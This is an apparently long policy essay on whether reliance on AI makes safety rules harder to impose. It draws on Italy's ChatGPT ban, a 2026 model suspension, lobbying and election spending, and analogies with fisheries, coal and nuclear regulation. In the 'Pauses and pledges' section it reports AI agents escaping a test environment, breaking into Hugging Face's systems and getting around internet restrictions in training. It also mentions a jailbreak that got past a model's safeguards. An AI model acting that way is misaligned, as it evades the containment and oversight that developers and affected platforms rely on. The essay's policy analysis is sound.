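*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier and more alarming version of these results, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The figure came from a sample of about 8,000 and referred to releases, which are finished versions of software. The affected group was users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4 per cent of them published a release on a given day, and three other measures of their activity showed no significant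 change. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since superseded the 50 per cent figure, so it is out of date as an estimate of the effect of banning AI.

Many Italians also seem to have bypassed the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on an index of search interest. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9 per cent higher over the week. GitHub's AI coding assistant remained available throughout.

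The study therefore covers only the first week of a block that some users could evade, on one product that was then about four months old. It is weak evidence of what would happen if every supplier stopped today. In the first half of 2026, businesses paid Anthropic alone about $13.1 billion in usage fees, which they presumably wouldn't have done if losing the models for a week made no difference. The Italian result is best treated as a baseline from before firms had reorganised their work around AI.

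### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take a leading model offline worldwide. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected organisations. Three days later, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, an export control directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way of checking its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

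Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It disagreed that this was a reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

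That is an argument from dependence, but Anthropic made it about a model that had been on sale for three days. Hardly any business could have reorganised its work around Fable 5 in that time, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. The suspension shows that a government can recall a very new model, but it is much weaker evidence that a government could recall one that firms had relied on for a year.

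Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The suspension had lasted 18 or 19 days, depending on whether the last day is counted. Workarounds like those used in Italy didn't help during that time, because Anthropic had switched off the model itself.

The press reported users' complaints but no measurements of lost output like those from Italy. Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter, which included almost all of the suspension. We can't tell how much more it would have sold without the suspension, but its business clearly didn't depend on this one model.

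The changes Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back may have disrupted some users' work more than the suspension did. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a new filter blocks sensitive requests before they reach the model, and that Anthropic warned it might also stop some legitimate coding work. A benchmarking group called BridgeMind reported that the model's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter was handing too many tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified this. Programmers can wait 19 days for a tool, but a filter that blocks ordinary work would disrupt them every day. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* adds that Anthropic agreed to work more closely with government agencies on testing future models before release.

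Users had more influence over the price. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions on 8 July and charge for it by use. After a backlash online, it extended subscribers' access to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). The extension was only four days, but it seems to have been a response to the complaints.

### People who are attached to a chatbot

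For people who use a chatbot for company, a rival's product may be no substitute, even if it is better in every other way. Replika, an app made by the company Luka, lets people create an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and that month Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Many users described the change as losing a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. This resembles grandfathering, in which a government exempts existing products or plants from a new rule.

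OpenAI also gave way to its users at first. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many of the users who protested were attached to the old model's manner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Narayanan and Kapur describe this kind of attachment as a form of lock-in with no clear equivalent in earlier software.

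In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its decision. It had waited until nearly everyone had moved to another model, and it gave the rest two weeks' notice. A regulator could do the same with a model that is merely unhealthy for some of its users, but it couldn't wait several months to withdraw one that helps people make weapons.

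In China, rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and companies withdrew features. A user who loses an AI companion because of one company's decision can look for a similar one elsewhere, but that is harder when a rule covers every company. China's government doesn't have to win competitive elections, so China's experience is poor evidence of what a democracy could enforce against the wishes of users attached to their AI companions.

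In these cases, users had more success against companies than against governments. Luka and OpenAI reversed their own decisions, and Anthropic postponed a price change. ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI responded to the regulator's concerns, and Fable 5 returned with a new filter. But these cases are few, and they leave out any orders that governments may have decided not to issue because they expected a large outcry.

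### Governments as customers

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a partial test of whether governments hesitate to stop a model their own offices use. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out.

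The six-month deadline was set during a political quarrel, so it may not reflect how long replacement takes. Still, it suggests that the government didn't think its armed forces could switch overnight, even though other American developers were keen to supply them. Dependence affected when the government would stop using Claude, but did not prevent the decision to stop. Anthropic then challenged the government in court. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 After US Security Concerns*, a thinly sourced report, the proceedings had allowed some agencies to keep using Anthropic's products while the case continued.

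The government was also objecting to a developer's limits on how it could use a model, which is the reverse of imposing a safety requirement. A state may accept disruption to get a more obedient supplier but be much less willing to accept it to get a safer one. The Fable 5 directive is slightly more relevant. The government issued it while agencies were still using other Anthropic products, but the order was aimed at foreigners. American officials could have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

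Governments that rely on foreign AI providers can have their supply interrupted by another country's regulator. The AZB reports that European officials were assessing the suspension while discussing how to depend less on foreign providers. A government is less exposed to decisions made abroad if it keeps contracts with two suppliers and occasionally checks that it can move work between them. It would also lose less if its own regulator suspended one of them.

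### Which requirements does dependence obstruct?

Dependence makes a safety requirement harder to impose only if the requirement takes away something that people are using.

| Requirement | What a dependent user loses |
|---|---|
| Publish test results or report incidents | Nothing |
| Test each model before release | Some time with the new model, while the old one keeps working |
| Filter out dangerous requests | Legitimate requests that the filter stops by mistake |
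| Withdraw a feature or a single model | Whatever an older or rival product can't replace |
| Stop every model | Everything that AI was doing |

Resistance to testing and reporting duties has to come from something other than dependence, such as the developer's wish to keep its results private or beat a rival to market. Dependence matters most for recalls and bans on particular features. When such an order covers only one supplier, how much dependence matters varies a great deal with lock-in.

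Dependence can still weaken a testing duty by making the penalty less credible. If the only penalty for skipping a test is suspension, a developer whose customers can't do without the product may expect the regulator to back down, as in Gersbach and Glazer's hold-up problem. A fine is more credible because the developer pays it and the customers keep the service. But a fine doesn't remove a dangerous model from use, so a regulator would also need the power to suspend.

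Another advantage of pre-release testing is that nobody depends on a model before it comes out. Even if the economy can no longer do without AI, a regulator can hold back the next model and customers, though perhaps disappointed, can keep using the one they have.

New models also replace old ones quickly. On OpenRouter, the ten most used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of usage, and none of them had existed in February. If a testing law passed that February had exempted every model already on the market, it would still have covered most of OpenRouter's usage by the end of the year, without forcing any model off the market. Coverage would probably grow more slowly among hospitals or banks, which may keep a model for years once they have checked that it works. A legislature could set an end date for the exemption that leaves them enough time to test a replacement.

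## How do AI developers differ from fishers and other resource users?

Fishery managers were dealing with industries that had outgrown their limits long before anyone regulated AI. Boats are expensive, owners borrow to buy them, and when a regulator cuts the catch, some boats sit idle in port. Economists also have a simple model of fishing, which makes it fairly easy to check which parts of the comparison with AI are accurate.

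### A shared stock of fish

In the simplest models, a resource user such as a fisher draws on a shared natural stock, ignores the cost to everyone else and obeys whatever limit the regulator sets. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that overfishing occurs because fish in the sea are common property. A fisher who leaves a fish in the water to grow will probably lose it to another boat. Economists combined his work with Schaefer's biological model to form the Gordon-Schaefer model.

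A fish stock grows fastest at a middling size. A fleet can catch each year's growth and leave the stock unchanged, but a larger fleet leaves a smaller stock, so each boat catches less. In the long run, the yearly catch is

q × f × K × (1 − q × f / r).

Here f is the number of boats, q is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year, K is the largest stock the sea can support, and r is the stock's growth rate when it is small. *Bioeconomic Models*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives an example in which q is 0.0004, K is 3.5 million tonnes and r is 0.36. Fish sell for $60 a tonne and a boat costs $30,000 a year to run. These numbers give the following results.

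| Boats | Fish left in the sea (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly profit per boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 | 2.4 million | 275,000 | $27,000 |
| 450 | 1.75 million | 315,000 | $12,000 |
| 578 | 1.25 million | 289,000 | Nothing |

The fleet's total profit is highest with 289 boats, at about $7.8 million a year. But anyone who adds another boat can catch $57,000 worth of fish a year at a cost of $30,000. In the long run, the new boat raises the whole fleet's sales by only $30,000, and the other $27,000 comes out of other boats' catches. The newcomer has no reason to care about that loss, so without a limit people keep adding boats until there are 578 and nobody makes a profit. By then, twice as many boats are catching about 5 per cent more fish, and the stock has fallen by almost half.

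A regulator can prevent this by allowing only 289 boats. In the model, that's the end of the matter.

### Boats bought in good years

Real regulators often find that the fleet is already too big. *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) describes how this happens, using an idea that *Uncertainty in Marine Management* traces to Caddy and Gulland ten years earlier. In a run of good years, owners invest in more boats and processing plants. When fish numbers return to normal, the industry asks the government for help because many jobs and a lot of money are at stake. The government typically pays subsidies, which people may think of as temporary, and the subsidies keep too many boats fishing. The paper calls this a ratchet effect, since nothing holds back investment in good years but strong pressure prevents owners from shrinking the fleet in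 bad ones.

Suppose the sea can sustain a catch of 100 units of fish a year. A limit of 100 idles no boats if the fleet can catch only 90, but the same limit idles a third of the fleet once owners have bought enough boats to catch 150. The owners of the idle boats still have loans to repay.

If the regulator had set the limit when the fleet could catch 90, owners would have had little reason to buy the extra boats, provided they believed the limit would survive the good years. In those years the sea might have sustained a catch of 150, and leaving 50 uncaught would have looked foolish.

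Uncertainty makes a limit harder to defend. Early in the California sardine fishery, state scientists warned that the catch couldn't keep growing and recommended a yearly quota. The industry opposed it and found other scientists who would state that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. The sardines collapsed, and the industry turned to the Peruvian anchoveta, whose catch fell from 10 million tonnes to almost nothing in a few years. In 1993 scientists still disagreed about how much of that fall was due to fishing and how much to El Niño.

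Ludwig and colleagues' conclusion that people inevitably overexploit resources seems too strong. They themselves give Pacific salmon as a counterexample. Alaska had record catches after managers let more fish spawn, though ocean conditions were also unusually favourable. Their practical advice to act before scientists agree and to prefer reversible actions is more persuasive.

### The ratchet in computing

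The arithmetic of the idle boats applies quite directly to AI developers, who also reserve capacity in good years and have to pay for much of it in bad ones. If a law limits a developer's training compute to 100 units a year, the developer can use all its capacity when it has 90 units but must leave a third idle when it has 150.

A limit on training would waste less equipment than the comparison with fishing suggests, because a developer can often use training chips to serve customers, whereas a fishing boat has few other uses. A limit on deployment would be more like a limit on fishing, because it could leave the chips used to serve customers idle.

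The comparison with a shared fish stock fits AI developers less well. A developer that releases a model too early wins all the new customers and bears only part of the risk, much as the owner of the 290th boat does. But fishers as a group are better off with the right limit, because they will later sell the fish they leave in the sea. Developers gain from a safety rule only if the harm it prevents would have hurt their own business. Most of the people it protects will probably be outside the industry, so developers have less reason than fishers to want a limit, even one that binds all of them.

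### What developers can do that fishers can't

The Gordon-Schaefer model assumes that fishing technology never changes. In practice it improves, which weakens a limit on the number of boats. If better gear doubled q in the example above, the permitted 289 boats would be equivalent to 578 boats with the old gear, and the stock would fall to 1.25 million tonnes without anyone breaking the limit.

This problem is much worse in AI, because developers do the research that makes the limit obsolete. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a developer could do with its permitted computing power what would have taken nine times as much two years earlier. To preserve the limit's original effect, a regulator would have to lower it every year and have the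 same argument with the industry each time. Barnett's alternative is to restrict some research as well, which would be harder to police.

Developers also know more about their products' risks than anyone else. California's scientists could study sardines without the industry's permission, but a regulator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. Barnett points out that a company could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. He suggests requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, protecting employees who speak out, and possibly placing permanent inspectors inside the companies, as the United States does with nuclear power.

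Developers also do much of the research on making AI safe, and some of it requires access to the newest models. A ban on training large models might therefore stop some safety research, whereas a ban on fishing doesn't stop marine biologists from working. This gives developers an argument against a halt that fishing companies don't have, though it supports exempting specific experiments more strongly than letting all training continue.

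Many users will also oppose the loss of a model they rely on, whereas people who can't buy sardines usually eat something else. And developers have unusually good tools for persuasion. Barnett mentions an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

A data centre is about as hard to move as a cod fishery, but AI researchers and models can leave the country. The leading open models take up about one terabyte each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. A country can probably stop large training runs on its own territory, but it would struggle to recall a model that someone had already copied abroad.

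### Few firms and traceable chips

A fisheries inspector may have to watch hundreds of boats across a large area of sea, whereas an AI regulator has only a few frontier developers to watch, each of which needs large numbers of specialised chips. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and that a handful of factories make virtually all of the advanced chips. Counting chips as they leave the factory is much easier than finding them years later.

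He expects this advantage to shrink because smugglers and legitimate buyers are spreading chips to more countries, and researchers are learning to train one model across many small sites. He also rates how easily governments could reverse each obstacle to restraint. He considers companies' political influence reversible, society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and both progress in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

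These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international agreement to halt frontier training. Their order does seem sensible, because voters can turn against an industry in one election, while a better training method stays known once researchers have found it. If Barnett is right, the case for acting early is stronger for tracking chips than for rules that face only commercial opposition. Tracking also costs little compared with a halt, and governments might want it for other reasons, such as enforcing export controls.

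### Fishers also lobby

Fishers, like AI developers, engage in politics, although the model assumes they take the rules as given. The sardine industry fought its quota, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes New England fishermen and their politicians vehemently opposing cuts to the catch there. According to Cato, they weren't being short-sighted, because if the stock recovered, idle trawlers would return and take much of the benefit.

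Suppose ten boat owners each give up $10,000 of fish this year so that the stock can recover, and the recovery is worth $300,000 later. If only those ten share it, each gets $30,000. If the recovery attracts another forty boats and all fifty owners share equally, each of the original ten gets $6,000, which is less than the $10,000 they gave up, so they should oppose the cut in catch.

Costello and Grainger (2018), in *Property Rights, Regulatory Capture, and Exploitation of Natural Resources*, turned this reasoning into a model in which a regulator mediates between current and future fishers. In the model, fishers with weak rights to the future catch press the regulator to allow too much fishing now. They tested this with data from fisheries around the world that adopted catch shares at different times. A catch share entitles its owner to a fixed percentage of each year's permitted catch.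 Costello and Grainger found that regulators were significantly more cautious where fishers had strong rights, especially with stocks with a history of overfishing.

So what fishers ask for depends on how much they would gain from restraint, and a government can change that. A government could do something similar for AI by giving each developer a fixed share of the permitted training, so that developers wouldn't lose their place by slowing down. This would remove one reason to race. But developers would still receive only a small part of the benefit of avoiding a disaster, so they would have less reason than fishers to ask for a low limit on the total. The scheme would also protect today's leading developers from newcomers.

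Even a regulator that gives in to the industry may do some good. *Overharvesting the Traditional Fishery with a Captured Regulator*, by Berck and Costello, models such a regulator, which limits fishing through measures such as shorter seasons and less efficient gear. The regulator allows overfishing and nobody makes a profit, but more fish remain than if anyone could fish freely. The AI equivalent might be a testing law that the leading developers helped write, which would be worse than a good law but possibly better than none.

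### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic and OpenAI have rapidly increased their federal lobbying. The figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.36 million | $0.56 million |
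| January to March 2026 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July to September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Older technology companies spend more, but their totals have grown less. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), up from $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Washington lobbying firms earned a total of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026).

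These sums are tiny compared with the companies' sales. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about one dollar on lobbying for every 8,000 dollars of revenue. Its lobbying spending has also grown more slowly than its revenue. First-quarter lobbying spending was a little over four times as high in 2026 as in 2025, while first-half revenue was nearly fourteen times as high. An industry's revenue is therefore a poor guide to its political spending, though Anthropic could easily afford to spend ten times as much on lobbying.

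Lobbying spending also can't all be counted as opposition to safety rules. According to Infobae, Anthropic's discussions with officials included chip export controls, children's online safety and a bill to make data centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI's included security tests for its most advanced models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. That protection could help developers warn one another about dangers or coordinate against their customers. The topics don't show which side a company took, so one would have to read the bills and the amendments it asked for.

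### The November 2026 elections

Developers and their investors spent far more on the midterm elections than on lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees opposed each other.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stricter rules and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei personally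 gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. An independent tracker counted only $79 million for the two groups combined. That tracker covers House and Senate races, so it would leave out spending such as the $2 million that Leading the Future put into Florida's race for governor.

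Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have defeated Bores without changing how the district's representative will vote. That money could still frighten other legislators who are considering writing such a law.

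The race also cost Leading the Future a second gift of $25 million, which Brockman cancelled because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly. Fishing crews presumably don't often persuade owners to stop funding political campaigns. Skilled researchers may have more influence over a developer than most employees have over their employers, because they can easily find work at a rival.

NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates in November, with two races still undecided, and for 10 of Public First's 17. These totals are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

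*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which counts the two industries together, reports that the side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The largest AI-related expenditure in the general election was the $4.8 million that committees linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

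Republicans lost many seats that autumn for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, so we can't conclude that the money itself hurt its recipients. But the public had become less sympathetic to the industry as it grew. Two thirds of voters in an exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. Data centres resemble fishing boats in that their owners want to keep using them, but they also seem to have created opponents.

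Leading the Future supported a candidate for governor of Florida who later favoured state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote ambitious state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

None of this guarantees a federal law. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate. An industry that can't defeat its critics at the polls may still find enough senators to block a bill, which is all it needs if it prefers the present rules.

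### Pauses and pledges

Some developers have also paused some work voluntarily. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic said that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

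Both companies have asked for others to be slowed down too. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

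Anthropic's voluntary safety policy used to commit it to pausing development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, seven months before the essay. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The fishery model may explain both the essay and the weaker pledge. If one boat stays in port, the others catch its fish, so an owner may sincerely want a limit for everyone and still refuse to stop alone. A boat with no rivals nearby can safely leave the fish until tomorrow, roughly like a developer with a large lead. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic took the same position in its S-1.

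Commercial dependence may also have contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge in February, but competition would be a sufficient reason even for a developer with no debts. Anthropic made that decision two months before it signed its computing agreement with Amazon. The timing doesn't rule out commercial pressure, since the company was already growing fast and may have been planning such deals.

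The summer's pauses show that a leading developer can stop important training for a few weeks and stay in business. A regulator could fairly cite them against a company that claimed any interruption would ruin it. They are weaker evidence about a mandatory pause, because the companies chose what to stop and for how long, and they mostly kept selling their existing models. The companies also stopped after something had gone wrong, whereas the pledge that Anthropic dropped was supposed to apply beforehand.

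On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI agreed at the White House to adopt internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no official can enforce it. The agreement is like a promise by fishing boat owners to record their catch honestly when nobody has set a catch limit.

A bill in Congress to slow down every developer would be a better test of what the companies want. A company could still object that American law doesn't bind developers in China. Legislators could then ask whether the company would support the same law as part of an international agreement.

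## What happened when other industries were regulated early or late?

In the five industries below, as with AI, most of the people at risk were outside the industry, unlike in fishing, where those who take too much mostly hurt other fishers. The rules came at very different stages. American officials restricted work on recombinant DNA before anyone sold a product made with it, but companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons for more than half a century before governments agreed to cut production.

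| Rule | Size of the industry | Knowledge of the harm | Who resisted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: guidelines of 1976 | University laboratories and a few start-ups | Conjecture | Some biologists | No known outbreak, and looser rules from 1978 |
| Coal power: laws of 1970 and 1977 | Nearly half of US electricity | Good evidence of damage to health | Owners of existing plants | Cleaner new plants, while old ones ran for longer |
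| Nuclear power: licences from 1954, backfit rule of 1985 | No commercial plants in 1954, nearly 100 reactors in 1985 | Theory at first, then the Three Mile Island accident | Utilities, over repeated changes | Upgrades that the regulator can justify |
| E-cigarettes: rule of 2016 | Thousands of products on sale | Addictive, with uncertain long-term effects | Manufacturers and vape shops | Four years of moving deadlines |
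| Chlorofluorocarbons: treaty of 1987 | A billion-dollar-a-year product | A theory from 1974, then the ozone hole | Producers, until 1986 | An almost complete end to production |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk.

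The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976, banning some experiments and assigning the rest to four levels of laboratory containment. Genentech, the first well-known company in the field, was then less than three months old.

The guidelines were binding only on some researchers. The NIH could withdraw money from a university that broke them, but had no such power over a company that took no federal grants. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to cover companies too. Biologists lobbied against the bills, and by then many of them thought the danger had been exaggerated. None of the bills passed, although the industry had hardly any revenue or employees, so an industry being small is evidently not enough to get a law passed.

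Researchers could study the main danger without releasing anything, which Gans calls lab learning. For example, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH had begun to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. The agency could change the guidelines quickly because it had written them itself and didn't need a vote in Congress. Collingridge wanted decisions to be easy to correct in this way.

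The restrictions did hinder some research while they lasted. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the work required the highest level of containment. Contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech and its partners succeeded first by building the human gene from chemicals, an approach the guidelines treated more leniently. US regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982, so patients don't seem to have waited long.

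### Old coal plants and new ones

Congress began regulating sulphur dioxide from power plants when coal was already the country's largest source of electricity. The gas damages people's lungs and causes acid rain. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited emissions from large new boilers, and amendments in 1977 in effect required new plants to install scrubbers. Existing plants were exempt from these federal standards unless their owners made major modifications, though states could regulate them. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that installing a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million.

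Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains why legislators often spare existing plants from new environmental rules. Adding pollution controls to a new plant is usually cheaper than adding them to an old one. It also seems unfair to change the rules after somebody has invested. And an existing plant has owners and workers who can complain to their representative, while an unbuilt plant has no workers yet.

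Lawmakers expected the exemption to stop mattering as old plants closed, because they thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. But the exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants open longer. Suppose an old plant earns $20 million a year before upkeep, and upkeep costs $10 million and rises by $1 million every year. The owner will close it after ten years. If a strict rule makes new plants more expensive, companies build fewer of them and electricity prices rise. The old plant may then earn $25 million a year, and the owner will keep it open for fifteen years.

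A stricter rule for new equipment can increase pollution for a while. Stavins describes an estimate that the 1981 US exhaust standards, which made new cars more expensive, reduced sales by 2 to 5 per cent over five years as drivers kept their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 per cent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards. After six years emissions were lower, because the old cars had worn out.

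Boilers last much longer than cars. The published version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that the exemption reduced a coal boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent. This implies a yearly chance of about 4 per cent without the exemption and 1.6 per cent with it. If those chances stayed constant, after 20 years 72 per cent of boilers with the exemption would still be running, compared with 44 per cent without it. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

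These estimates depend on statistical adjustments for age, size and other differences between boilers. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less and retired more often than regulated ones, as one would expect of older machines. The dollar figure is especially uncertain. The 2022 draft put the damage for 1998 at $65 billion, which the published estimate replaces. The effect on retirement has more support. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, by Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, also found that coal plants in 31 countries retired later where the rules favoured old plants more strongly.

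Simply threatening to remove the exemption may not reduce pollution. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* examines periods when the US government became stricter with owners who modified exempt plants. Owners spent less on plants at risk of losing the exemption, presumably to avoid triggering the rules, but the stricter enforcement had no discernible effect on emissions.

In 1990, Congress found a better way to include old plants. It set a national cap on sulphur dioxide emissions and let companies trade permits. Existing plants got free permits based on how much fuel they had burned. Owners kept receiving the permits even after closing their plants, so the free permits reduced the cost of the cap without giving owners a reason to keep old boilers running.

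An early, weak law may also have made later ones cheaper to comply with. The first federal Clean Air Act, in 1963, placed few demands on power companies, but they could see from it that regulation was coming. According to *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, among plants in areas that failed the later federal air standards, only those opened before 1963 had large and lasting falls in productivity. Utilities had designed and located the newer plants with regulation in mind.

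The damage from the exemption is measured against a rule that treats old and new plants alike. Such a rule might never have passed in 1977, and a law that covered only new plants was probably better in the long run than no law.

### New demands on licensed nuclear plants

The United States imposed binding rules on nuclear power before the industry had customers. In 1954, Congress required commercial reactors to have licences, three years before the first large American nuclear power station began to operate. But regulators kept finding new problems, particularly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and utilities had to alter existing plants to fix them.

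A backfit is a change that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires after approving a nuclear plant's construction. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the commission and the utilities disagreed about which changes counted as backfits, and that senior officials needed to review the demands for them properly. The commission's 1985 backfit rule settled the definition, which covers any new or amended regulation, or new staff interpretation of a regulation, imposed after that approval.

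Under the rule's current text in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations, the commission must normally justify the change in a documented analysis. It can require the change only if doing so would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public and the costs are justified.

Suppose a new valve costs $15 million and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If an accident would do $10 billion of damage, the valve prevents an average of $500,000 of damage a year. For a plant with 40 years left to run, that adds up to $20 million, so the valve passes a simple cost test. If the regulator discovers the problem when the plant has only 20 years left, the total is $10 million and the valve fails the test, even though the yearly danger is the same.

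Under NRC guidelines, the usual cost test doesn't apply when a plant doesn't meet its existing requirements or when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. A federal appeals court struck down the first version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the commission consider costs even when deciding what protection was adequate. The commission issued a corrected version in 1988.

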